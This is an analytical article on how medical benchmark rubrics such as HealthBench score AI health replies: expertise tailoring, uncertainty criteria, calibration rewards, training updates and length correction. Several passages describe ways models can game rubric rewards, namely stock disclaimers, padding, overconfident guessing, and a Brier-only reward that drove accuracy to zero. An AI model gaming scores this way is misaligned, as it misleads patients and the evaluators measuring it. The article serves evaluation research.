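Let $p$ be the probability that a patient wrote the message. Answering as if to a patient has an expected score of $p$, and answering as if to a nurse has $1-p$. The reply with both parts has

$$0.7p + 0.85(1-p) = 0.85 - 0.15p$$

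which is the highest of the three when $p$ is between about 18% and 74%. Outside that range, guessing scores better. A model trained on these rubrics would therefore learn to guess once it was fairly confident, even though it would still be wrong in up to a quarter of cases.

Mistaking a patient for a nurse is more harmful than the reverse. A nurse who is told to ring the clinic loses a minute, but a patient who gets the answer meant for a nurse may skip doses without anyone checking for bleeding. Clipping gives both mistakes a score of 0.

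Asking for the user's role earns no points here because neither rubric has a criterion for it, and a single-turn score doesn't count the better answer the model could give after the user replies. The model could instead give the plain summary and end by asking whether the user is a patient or a professional. This adds only one sentence and gives a patient everything they need immediately. A nurse would have to reply to get the technical version, and the single-turn score for a nurse's question would still be 0.

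Rubric writers who prefer the reply with both parts could exempt dosing details from the penalty when the reply clearly directs them to the person managing the warfarin. The patient's score would then rise to 1.0. However, the patient would still have to read past instructions meant for someone else, and a length-adjusted score like HealthBench Professional's could reduce that gain.

### HealthBench Professional: a test with a known reader

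Models have little need to infer the user's expertise in HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, because every user in its 525 conversations is a clinician. The tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to The Decoder. In about a third of the conversations, doctors were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The physicians who wrote the conversations came from 50 countries and 26 specialties, according to *MDIA*.

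OpenAI released the test alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for verified US physicians, pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications. Verification establishes that the user is a clinician, which a general chatbot would have to guess. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the product, about 11 points higher than outside it. But the product also has its own clinical search, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from knowing that the reader is a clinician.

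Expertise varies even among clinicians. A pharmacist may know more than a surgeon about drug interactions and less about reading a scan. Some tasks also have a second reader, such as a patient. *MDIA* describes a request to translate a patient leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever. Loperamide is unsafe in diarrhoea with fever, so the *MDIA* system either refuses or adds a warning in the language of the leaflet. That warning has to make sense to the patient as well as to a clinician who understands the word "contraindicated".

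*InclusionMed* tagged the tasks in HealthBench Professional by the medical expertise they require. All ten of its top-ranked models did best on patient communication, with a median of 69.1, compared with 55.5 for clinical decision-making. Patient communication scores ranged from 51.3 for Qwen3.8 Max to 82.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Because the users are clinicians, these scores reflect how well models help professionals communicate with patients more than how well they recognise that an unlabelled message comes from a patient. *InclusionMed*'s overall index doesn't test that ability either. It includes no benchmark aimed mainly at patients, and it dropped the original HealthBench because the scores of the eight models tested were too hard to tell apart.

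### Results by theme, and the evidence on training

The most detailed training results come from *InfiMed-ORBIT*, which trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with machine-written rubrics on up to 28,000 medical dialogues. These are the model's scores out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1, which did not receive this training, for comparison.

| Model | Expertise-tailored communication (theme) | Context-seeking (theme) | Completeness (axis) | Communication quality (axis) |
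|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 8.6 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 57.5 |
| After 2,000 dialogues | 26.6 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 45.3 |
| After 8,000 dialogues | 28.0 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| After 28,000 dialogues | 30.9 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 42.1 |

The score for expertise-tailored communication more than tripled, although context-seeking improved much more. But theme scores also reflect completeness, which rose from almost nothing to 48.9, while communication quality, which includes technical level, fell by about 15 points. The higher expertise score may therefore reflect fuller replies that fit the reader less well. The published scores can't confirm this because they don't report communication quality separately for the conversations about expertise. The training dialogues were medical consultations, where the person asking is normally a patient, so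 training gave the model little incentive to tell readers apart.

Other training projects provide even less evidence. Lyu and colleagues include the reader's expertise in their rubrics and raise the same small model's HealthBench Hard score from 5.2 to 24.4 on the original 7,034 questions, but they don't break the result down by theme. *RubricsTree* (2026) removes conversations between clinicians from its training data, so the reader is always a patient. *CLR-voyance* (2026) includes expertise-specific communication among its seven rubric themes, but trains models for decisions about hospital inpatients, where the reader is presumably a clinician. *Health-SCORE* derives its general criteria only from HealthBench's health data tasks. None of these projects reports training a model on the same question from two kinds of reader, as in the warfarin example, and then checking whether its replies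 to them differ more.

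## Criteria that reward stating uncertainty

A model can be unsure of a health answer for different reasons, and the best reply depends on the reason. For example, the parent of the feverish child might ask how much paracetamol to give, whether alternating it with ibuprofen would make the child more comfortable, and whether they could give aspirin instead.

The right dose depends on the child's weight, which the parent can supply, so that uncertainty is reducible. The uncertainty about alternating the two medicines is irreducible, because nothing the parent adds will resolve it. Trials suggest that alternating lowers a fever somewhat more than either medicine alone, but they haven't settled whether it makes children feel better. The aspirin question has a settled answer. Children shouldn't take aspirin unless a doctor prescribes it, because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that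 damages the liver and brain.

| Question | What is uncertain | Good reply | Faulty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol? | The child's weight | Asks for the weight, or gives the dose for each weight band | "Doses vary, so be careful." |
| Would alternating make the child more comfortable? | What the trials show | Says that trials haven't settled this | Promises that it works, or asks for more details first |
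| Can I give aspirin instead? | Nothing | "No, unless a doctor has prescribed it." | "Some experts advise caution with aspirin." |

A conditional answer, such as one that lists a dose for each weight band, deals with uncertainty without hedging, since each line can be stated with full confidence. A grader that checks only for words like "may" and "might" would miss this.

Physicians tagged some HealthBench conversations as having any reducible uncertainty (from missing context or ambiguous phrasing), only irreducible uncertainty, or none. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none, but about the same with irreducible uncertainty as with none (1.01 times). So even when medicine has no answer, physicians apparently agree fairly well on what a reply should do about it. However, the tags explain only about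 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Lyu and colleagues define the terms differently, calling uncertainty irreducible if resolving it takes an in-person examination, measurement or test. A changing mole is an example, because a biopsy can rule out cancer but a description can't. Under their principle for such cases, a reply should state the limits of advice given without an examination, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a way to find out more. This is good advice about the mole, but no test could settle the parent's question of whether alternating medicines helps. Training data that mixed the two definitions could teach a model to recommend tests that can't answer the question.

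Examinations and tests can make a large difference to a diagnosis. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* describes a study of 21 models in JAMA Network Open. Given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time. With examination findings and lab results, their accuracy rose above 90%.

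### Calibration and the Brier score

How sure a reply should sound also depends on how often the model is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests models on clinical multiple-choice questions with missing information or no correct option, and asks whether they remain calibrated. If $c$ is the confidence a model states, it is calibrated when, for every level $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct}\mid c = p) = p$$

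Of 100 claims that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, about 80 are true. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its users can't tell from the confidence which answers are right.

The Brier score gives a penalty for each claim. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and let $a$ be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The penalty is $(q-a)^2$. If the claim is true with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

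$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the claim is. The second is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and grows with the difference between them. Scoring rules are called proper when stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.6. A model that states 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. If it states 0.95, the penalty is 0.0025 when the claim is true and 0.9025 when it is false, so the expected penalty is 0.3625. The model therefore does better by stating its uncertainty accurately. A stated confidence of 0.25 is equally far from 0.6 and has the same expected penalty as 0.95, so excessive caution is penalised as much as overconfidence of the same size.

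### What a yes-or-no criterion rewards

A criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" lacks this property, because it gives the same points whether or not the model is unsure. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for acknowledging uncertainty, 8 for a correct fact and −8 for the wrong version of that fact. If the grader treats a hedged claim like a plain one when it checks the fact, the expected points are as follows.

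| Reply | Model is 60% sure | Model is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| States the claim plainly | 1.6 | 7.84 |
| States the claim and adds that it may be wrong | 6.6 | 12.84 |
| Says only that it doesn't know | 5 | 5 |

Adding the hedge gains 5 points in both columns, so a model trained on the yes-or-no criterion would learn to attach a stock disclaimer to everything, and users could not tell from the disclaimer which claims to doubt. Under the Brier score, by contrast, stating 60% confidence instead of 99% in a claim that is 99% likely to be true raises the expected penalty from about 0.01 to 0.16.

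The word "appropriate" in HealthBench's criteria is meant to prevent this, as in the hedging criterion for the user who demanded a final cause for a headache. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested earned the points by saying it couldn't give a diagnosis from the limited information. That was reasonable in this conversation, but the same sentence would fit almost any message about a symptom. The grader has to judge each time whether the hedge is appropriate.

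Physicians can label each question in advance as open or settled. But their labels describe the medical evidence, which may differ from what the model knows. For example, any drug reference will confirm that the antibiotic metronidazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, but a small model might be only 60% sure of it. If the rubric takes off points for hedging on a settled question, the model scores best by stating its guess as fact. Conversely, a model can be 99% sure that the evidence on alternating fever medicines is unsettled, and should say so confidently.

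A model can therefore earn full marks for hedging on labelled cases by learning which topics physicians consider uncertain, even if its confidence in its own answers becomes no more reliable.

### How grading rewards guessing

Exam-style tests create a different incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three OpenAI authors, argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. In its basic example, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

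"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns zero, so the model should answer only if it is more than $t$ sure. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering ($0.8 - 0.2 \times 9$), so it should say that it doesn't know. At 95%, it would expect to gain half a point by answering.

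Rubrics like HealthBench's can reduce the incentive to guess, since they deduct points for certain errors and award points for expressing uncertainty. But using a rubric doesn't by itself remove that incentive. Kalai and colleagues note that WildBench, where language models grade answers using a rubric, may score "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains made-up facts.

The same calculation works for a single fact in a rubric. Suppose that the correct fact earns $w$ points, the wrong version costs $f$ points and leaving it out earns nothing. Ignoring any points for hedging, it pays to state the fact when $pw > (1-p)f$, or

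$$p > \frac{f}{w+f}$$

If a correct fact earns 8 points and an error loses 8, the model should state the fact when it is more than 50% sure. If the error loses only 2, the threshold falls to 20%. If no criterion penalizes the error, the threshold falls to zero and any guess is worth making. Each fact in a rubric therefore has an unstated confidence threshold, which depends on whether physicians foresaw the mistake and how many points they deducted for it.

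In their exam argument, Kalai and colleagues compare guessing with admitting ignorance, but an open-ended reply to a health question can do both by stating a guess and adding that it may be wrong. With a loose hedging criterion, this was the best option in both columns of the table above. A badly written rubric therefore encourages guessing with a disclaimer, rather than the bluffing encouraged by right-or-wrong grading.

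The argument applies least well to reducible uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong tests give no credit for requesting clarification, but their mathematical framework excludes errors that depend on something the user has not written. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model takes the question to be about mobile phones. The child's missing weight is the same kind of problem, because even a model that could reproduce every dosing table without error could not determine the right dose without it.

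### Confident answers in practice

Some chatbots give confident but wrong answers to health questions. In a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers, counting one as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), 49.6% of answers were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly problematic).

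The chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They refused to answer only twice. If they sounded equally confident in good and bad answers, users couldn't tell the two apart by tone. The study didn't measure calibration, though, which would require comparing the confidence of individual answers with their accuracy.

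The Straits Times reports that 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. This matters for rubrics because they mostly grade open-ended replies. It also suggests that multiple-choice tests can make models look safer than they are.

The overall error rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers tested free versions of the chatbots from February 2025 and deliberately worded their prompts to elicit misinformation. BMJ Group reports that they acknowledged this could overstate the problem. Carsten Eickhoff, who wrote the Straits Times article, counters that most people use free versions and few word their questions carefully. He has a point, since a frightened patient might well ask which alternative clinics can cure cancer. But prompts designed to elicit misinformation can't show how often chatbots go wrong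 in everyday conversations.

Newer chatbots made fewer serious errors in a much narrower test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury from four products, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. The questions and definitions differ too much from those in the BMJ Open study for a comparison to show whether chatbots have improved.

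More hedging would not have fixed every problem Tiller and colleagues found. They paid particular attention to false balance, where an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as if both had support. If a patient asks about alternative clinics, answering "opinions differ" would meet a criterion for acknowledging uncertainty but mislead the patient, who needs to be told plainly that no alternative therapy has been shown to cure cancer.

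### Penalising needless hedging

Rubric writers can pair two criteria, giving 5 points for expressing uncertainty when a question is open and taking off 5 for hedging when it is settled. Physicians include whichever one suits the conversation. The model doesn't see the rubric, so it has to judge which applies. If it thinks the question is open with probability $u$, the expected value of hedging is

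$$5u - 5(1-u) = 10u - 5$$

which is positive only if $u$ is above 0.5. Larger penalties raise the threshold. With 5 points to gain and 10 to lose, the model should hedge only if it is more than two-thirds sure that physicians consider the question open.

Pairing therefore stops a model from gaining by hedging everything, provided the training data contain enough settled questions. But it treats all degrees of hedging alike, so "almost certainly" and "there is a slight chance" would both count as expressing uncertainty. Pairing also doesn't help a model that is uncertain about metronidazole, because $u$ is the probability that the question is open to physicians. The model can be certain that an answer exists but uncertain what it is, and still lose points for expressing that uncertainty.

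A partial fix is to waive the hedging penalty when the model says it doesn't know a settled fact and tells the user where to check it, such as with a pharmacist. The model would still miss the points for the fact. Whether it then says it doesn't know or guesses confidently depends on how many points a wrong answer loses.

Some training methods make pairing harder. In their instructions for drafting rubrics, Lyu and colleagues ask for criteria in "positive, additive form", which rules out deductions. A rubric in this form could instead award points for a plain answer, with a criterion such as "says clearly that the parent should not give aspirin". That criterion rewards a firm answer only where the physicians know it is correct, and a vague warning about aspirin wouldn't earn the points.

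### Naming what is unknown

A more specific criterion requires the reply to state what is uncertain and why. For the question about alternating medicines, a physician might give 6 points for "says that trials have not settled whether alternating makes children more comfortable" and 2 for explaining that few trials measured comfort well. A stock disclaimer would get none of these points. For the question about dose, the criterion could be "says that the dose depends on the child's weight", which a conditional answer would also meet.

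Such criteria require a hedge to be a factual claim about the evidence, which a grader can check against what the physician wrote. They take more work to write because someone has to find out what is unknown about each question, and they go out of date when a new trial resolves the uncertainty. They reward a model for identifying the limits of medical knowledge, which is useful but doesn't ensure that the model is calibrated about everything else.

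Physicians may also want a reply to express the right degree of uncertainty, for example by calling a diagnosis possible when it isn't yet probable. Graders seem to have trouble with this. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash several statements from clinical text and asked it to rank them by certainty. The model put two statements in the right order 86% of the time, but ranked five correctly only 48% of the time. Ranking five is much harder, and guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the model clearly judged certainty fairly well. But it had trouble distinguishing "probable" from "possible", a distinction a doctor might base a decision on.

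The same work shows why the degree of uncertainty matters when a model summarises or edits medical notes. It used 1,200 documents with 9,184 statements marked at five levels of uncertainty. With a basic prompt, all three models tested kept the original level less than half the time. They removed the uncertainty altogether from about two in five of the statements they retained, turning suspected conditions into definite ones. A more guarded prompt helped only slightly. Criteria for these tasks are easier to write because the summary should be as uncertain as the original note. A rubric could give points for "describes pneumonia as possible" and take off more for "states that the patient has pneumonia".

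### Rewarding calibration directly

The remaining option is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a 0.6 chance of being right, a model that states 0.6 has an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.24 = 0.36$. Stating 0.95 lowers this to 0.2375. When the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$, the expected reward simplifies to $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

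The first term is essential because, if the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, a model could give a wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. This seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). A reward labelled "Brier Score" reduced a small model's accuracy to zero on trivia questions of medium difficulty, although the model's calibration was almost perfect. Three other rewards based on the Brier score kept accuracy between 53% and 63% on the same questions.

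Logarithmic loss is another proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty in the formula, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a trivia dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

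| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on questions like those in training, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, training on correctness alone made calibration worse. RLCR roughly halved the error there to 0.21, which means that stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The reward accounted for most of the gain. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. None of the datasets was a medical test, so calibration on health questions could be better or worse.

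The missing paragraphs resemble the missing facts in a health question, but RLCR doesn't reward the model for asking about them. The model learns to give its best answer with less confidence. The parent could then get a single dose labelled "30% sure", which is less useful than a request for the child's weight. A calibration reward therefore can't replace criteria that reward asking for missing context.

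Later work has mostly kept the same formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from a reward for correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning as well as in its final answer. Medical applications remain scarce. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model for clinical decisions, and higher confidence increases the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The method needs no examples of correct confidence, but like RLCR it needs a way to tell whether each answer is correct.

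Health advice has no single answer to check. Developers could split it into claims, have the model state its confidence in each and have physicians decide which are true. They could then subtract the average Brier penalty from the rubric score. But a model could lower that average by padding its reply with obvious claims, such as that fevers are common in children. Developers would also have to balance the penalty against the rubric score. In a 20-point rubric, a 5-point criterion for a definite recommendation is worth 0.25. Raising the stated confidence in a claim from 0.6 to 0.95 adds only 0.1225 to its expected penalty, so a model could gain by overstating its confidence to meet the criterion.

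Users may not want a percentage after every claim. Kalai and colleagues warn that explicit probabilities can sound unnatural, such as being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. The model could report its confidence separately for training, but the words users read might not match those numbers. A grader would have to check, for example, that "probably" appears with a confidence of about 70% and "almost certainly" with one above 95%, so it would again face the difficulty of judging degrees of uncertainty.

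Irreducible uncertainty is a further problem because a Brier score requires a known outcome, and nobody yet knows whether "alternating the medicines makes children more comfortable" is true. Physicians can still judge the claim that trials have not settled the question, and a criterion that names what is unknown already rewards a reply for saying so.

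## Why a single-turn score favours the complete answer

When a model asks a question, most of the benefit comes in its next reply, which a single-turn score leaves out. In the reply the grader marks, a question usually earns points under one criterion, whereas a few sentences of advice can meet four or five. An invented rubric for the parent who asks how much paracetamol to give shows how large the gap can be.

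### Four replies to the parent

Suppose the model writes four replies. The first asks for the child's age and weight and says which signs need urgent care in the meantime, such as a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The second asks no questions and gives the dose per kilogram, the maximum daily dose, the danger signs and advice on when to see a doctor. The third is the same as the second, plus a sentence asking for the weight. The fourth gives a single dose, as if the weight had been given, but is otherwise the same as the second.

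| Criterion | Points | Question first | Complete answer | Answer-and-ask | One confident dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for age or weight | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gives the weight-based rule | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gives the daily maximum | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists danger signs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
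| States one dose as if the weight were known | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total out of 35** | | 17 | 28 | 35 | 12 |
| **Score** | | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The complete answer scores 11 points, or 0.31, higher than the clarifying question. It deserves some of that lead, because a parent who never writes back has the rule and knows when to see a doctor. But the rubric gives all 8 points for the rule whether or not the parent can use it. The parent still has to multiply the dose by the child's weight and convert milligrams into millilitres of syrup, which a tired parent can easily get wrong. The model could do this calculation in its next reply, but the rubric gives no points for that.

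The reply that confidently gives a dose comes last, though only 5 points below the reply that asks a question. It loses 8 points for guessing and earns 20 for the rest of its advice. If the physicians hadn't foreseen this fault, it would score 20/35, or 0.57, and beat the reply that asks, even though it might give a small child the dose for a much bigger one.

The example gives the complete answer a higher score than models usually earn on difficult conversations, where they rarely cover 80% of a rubric. On HealthBench Hard, the eight models listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) average between 30% and 42% before any correction for length. A long reply to the parent that left out the weight-based rule and used too much jargon would earn 16 points, fewer than the question. So asking first can score higher when the model doesn't know enough to give a good answer, but this becomes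 less likely as models learn more medicine.

### How many points asking would need

The question-first reply and the complete answer both earn the 10 points for danger signs and plain language. If asking is worth $a$ points, the question-first reply wins only if

$$10 + a > 28, \quad\text{so}\quad a > 18$$

HealthBench allows at most 10 points for a criterion. If asking earned all 10, the question-first reply would score 20/38, or 0.53, and the complete answer 28/38, or 0.74. The question-first reply leaves out advice worth 18 points, so asking would have to earn more than 18 for that reply to score higher. Each further criterion about content raises that threshold, and HealthBench conversations have a median of 11 criteria, several more than this rubric has.

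The cap applies to each criterion, so a physician could get around it by splitting the question into two criteria. Suppose a reply earns 10 points for asking the child's weight and another 10 for asking whether the child has already had paracetamol today. A question-first reply that asks both then scores 30 out of 48, and the complete answer scores 28. But an answer-and-ask reply that asks both scores all 48. It meets every positive criterion that the question-first reply meets, plus the ones about advice, so it can't score lower on those criteria however the points are assigned.

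Only a deduction could do that. A physician who wanted the model to learn the child's age before giving any dosing information could deduct points for giving it sooner. With the original rubric, the deduction would have to be more than 11 points to put the complete answer below the question, and more than 18 to put the answer-and-ask reply below the question. Both are over the limit for a single criterion.

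Few physicians would want such a deduction for paracetamol. One rule covers almost every child, the danger signs are the same whatever the weight, and the answer-and-ask reply is the best of the four. Dizziness is a harder case because it has dozens of causes, and a reply with advice for each would run to several pages. A doctor would ask a few questions first, and a short reply that did the same would probably help more than the full list, but a rubric with a criterion for each important cause would still give the list a higher score.

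Asking first therefore conflicts strongly with answering, but a reply that answers and also asks is only mildly affected, because it gets the points for both. Such a reply takes the user longer to read.

### What training would do with these scores

GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. These four have a mean score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.26.

| Reply | Score | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
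|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 0.49 | −0.17 | −0.7 |
| Complete answer | 0.80 | +0.14 | +0.6 |
| Answer-and-ask | 1.00 | +0.34 | +1.3 |
| One confident dose | 0.34 | −0.31 | −1.2 |

The update favours the answer-and-ask reply most, so the model becomes more likely to ask questions alongside an answer. It also makes the question-first reply less likely, even though that reply earned every point available for asking.

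The result is worse if no reply in the group both answers and asks. Suppose the third reply is instead an otherwise complete answer that omits the daily maximum and earns 23 points. The group mean is then 20 points, and the question-first reply, with 17, has an advantage of −0.5. Because it is the only reply that asks, the update makes asking less likely, even though the criterion was written to encourage it. The criterion's effect therefore depends on whether the model, at the start of training, asks questions alongside an answer or instead of one.

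The criterion can't distinguish between replies in a group if none of them asks a question, and such groups could be common. If a model asks in 2% of its replies and the samples are independent, about 8% of groups of four and 28% of groups of 16 would include a question. In the other groups, the replies differ only in their advice, and the update favours those that meet more of the remaining criteria, which tends to make replies longer as training goes on. Developers could get questions into more groups by first training the model on replies that both answer and ask, or by sampling more replies to each prompt.

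### The correction for length

OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for the length of the reply. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company explained that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it write more, without making it safer or more useful. The adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(L - 2000)$$

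where $s$ is the ordinary rubric score, $L$ is the length of the final reply in characters and $c$ is a constant for each test. OpenAI estimated the correction by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, so $c$ reflects how much those models' scores typically change with length.

| Test | Points (out of 100) per 500 characters | $c$ per character, for scores from 0 to 1 |
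|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.0000040 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 0.0000294 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 0.0000598 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 0.0000784 |

The rate for HealthBench Consensus is close to zero, probably because recent models already score about 95 on it and can gain little by writing more. Extra length raises scores the most on HealthBench Hard, where most points are still available.

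Descriptions of the correction differ on whether it raises the scores of short replies. *MDIA* mentions only a penalty for each character beyond 2,000, but OpenAI states that shorter responses receive "a corresponding positive adjustment", and its published scores are consistent with this. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reports that a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,450 characters per reply on HealthBench Hard and scored 27.1 before the adjustment and 31.4 after it. The formula gives the same 4.3-point increase for a reply 550 characters under the threshold.

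A short question should therefore benefit. The next table applies the correction to the four replies, with invented lengths.

| Reply | Characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted at the Professional rate | Adjusted at the Hard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 600 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.595 |
| Complete answer | 3,000 | 0.800 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| Answer-and-ask | 3,100 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.914 |
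| One confident dose | 2,500 | 0.343 | 0.328 | 0.304 |

At the higher rate, the complete answer still outscores the question, but by 0.13 instead of 0.31. For every 500 of its extra 2,400 characters, the complete answer earns about 6.5 points out of 100, and the correction subtracts only 3.9. The two would score the same if the complete answer grew to about 4,600 characters without earning more points, or to about 11,300 at the Professional rate.

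The correction hardly affects the choice between the complete answer and the answer-and-ask reply. The extra question adds 100 characters, which lowers the score by less than 0.01, and earns 0.20. This favours asking, but the penalty for a sentence of advice that might not be needed is almost as small. At the Hard rate, 150 characters lower the score by about 0.012, while a 5-point criterion in this rubric is worth 0.14. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score if there is more than an 8% chance that the rubric rewards it. A stock disclaimer or advice about a rare complication could easily meet that condition.

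OpenAI describes the correction as a way to report scores and says that prompts don't give models details of the length penalty. A developer could also use the corrected score as a training reward. At the Hard rate, the question-first reply would then score 0.04 below its group's mean instead of 0.17, so the training update would barely discourage it.

However, the formula would also reward saying very little. Unless the developer capped the bonus, a blank reply that earned nothing from the rubric would get 15.7 points out of 100 at the Hard rate, only 4.5 points less than GPT-5.3 Instant earned on HealthBench Hard with real answers (20.2). Developers who train with such a correction could give the bonus only to replies that meet some minimum standard, such as mentioning the danger signs.

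### Scores with and without the correction

OpenAI's published results show how much the correction can change a comparison. The first two models in this table date from 2025 and the rest from 2026.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Hard, mean characters | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Professional, mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.6 | 34.7 | 2,880 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 |
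| GPT-5.1 | 41.4 | 25.4 | 4,049 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 2,161 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 2,289 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 31.1 | 33.1 | 1,751 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.3 | 32.7 | 2,199 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 3,618 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July) | 31.4 | 32.0 | 1,923 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 3,389 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 21.3 | 22.9 | 1,794 | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 |
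| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 27.1 | 31.4 | 1,450 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 2,894 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 24.9 | 28.7 | 1,523 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 2,920 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score almost the same on HealthBench Hard before the correction for length, but GPT-5.1's replies are about 40% longer, and the correction puts it 9 points behind. GPT-5.5 leads the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.7 points on the ordinary score, but Sol leads by 1.6 points after the correction because its replies are shorter. Anyone who compares an unadjusted score from one paper with an adjusted score from another could easily misjudge which model scores higher.

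Part of a reported improvement can also come from brevity. The August version of Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, by 8.5 points on the adjusted HealthBench Hard score. Of these, 5.8 come from meeting more of the rubric and 2.7 from writing less. Writing less may well help users, but it is not the same as giving better advice.

On HealthBench Hard, none of the 2026 models in the table beats GPT-5, with or without the length correction. On HealthBench Professional, though, adjusted scores rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, and it recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. HealthBench Professional also penalises length less. All ten models' replies on it average more than 2,000 characters, so the correction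 lowers every score, but the penalty rate is well under half that of HealthBench Hard.

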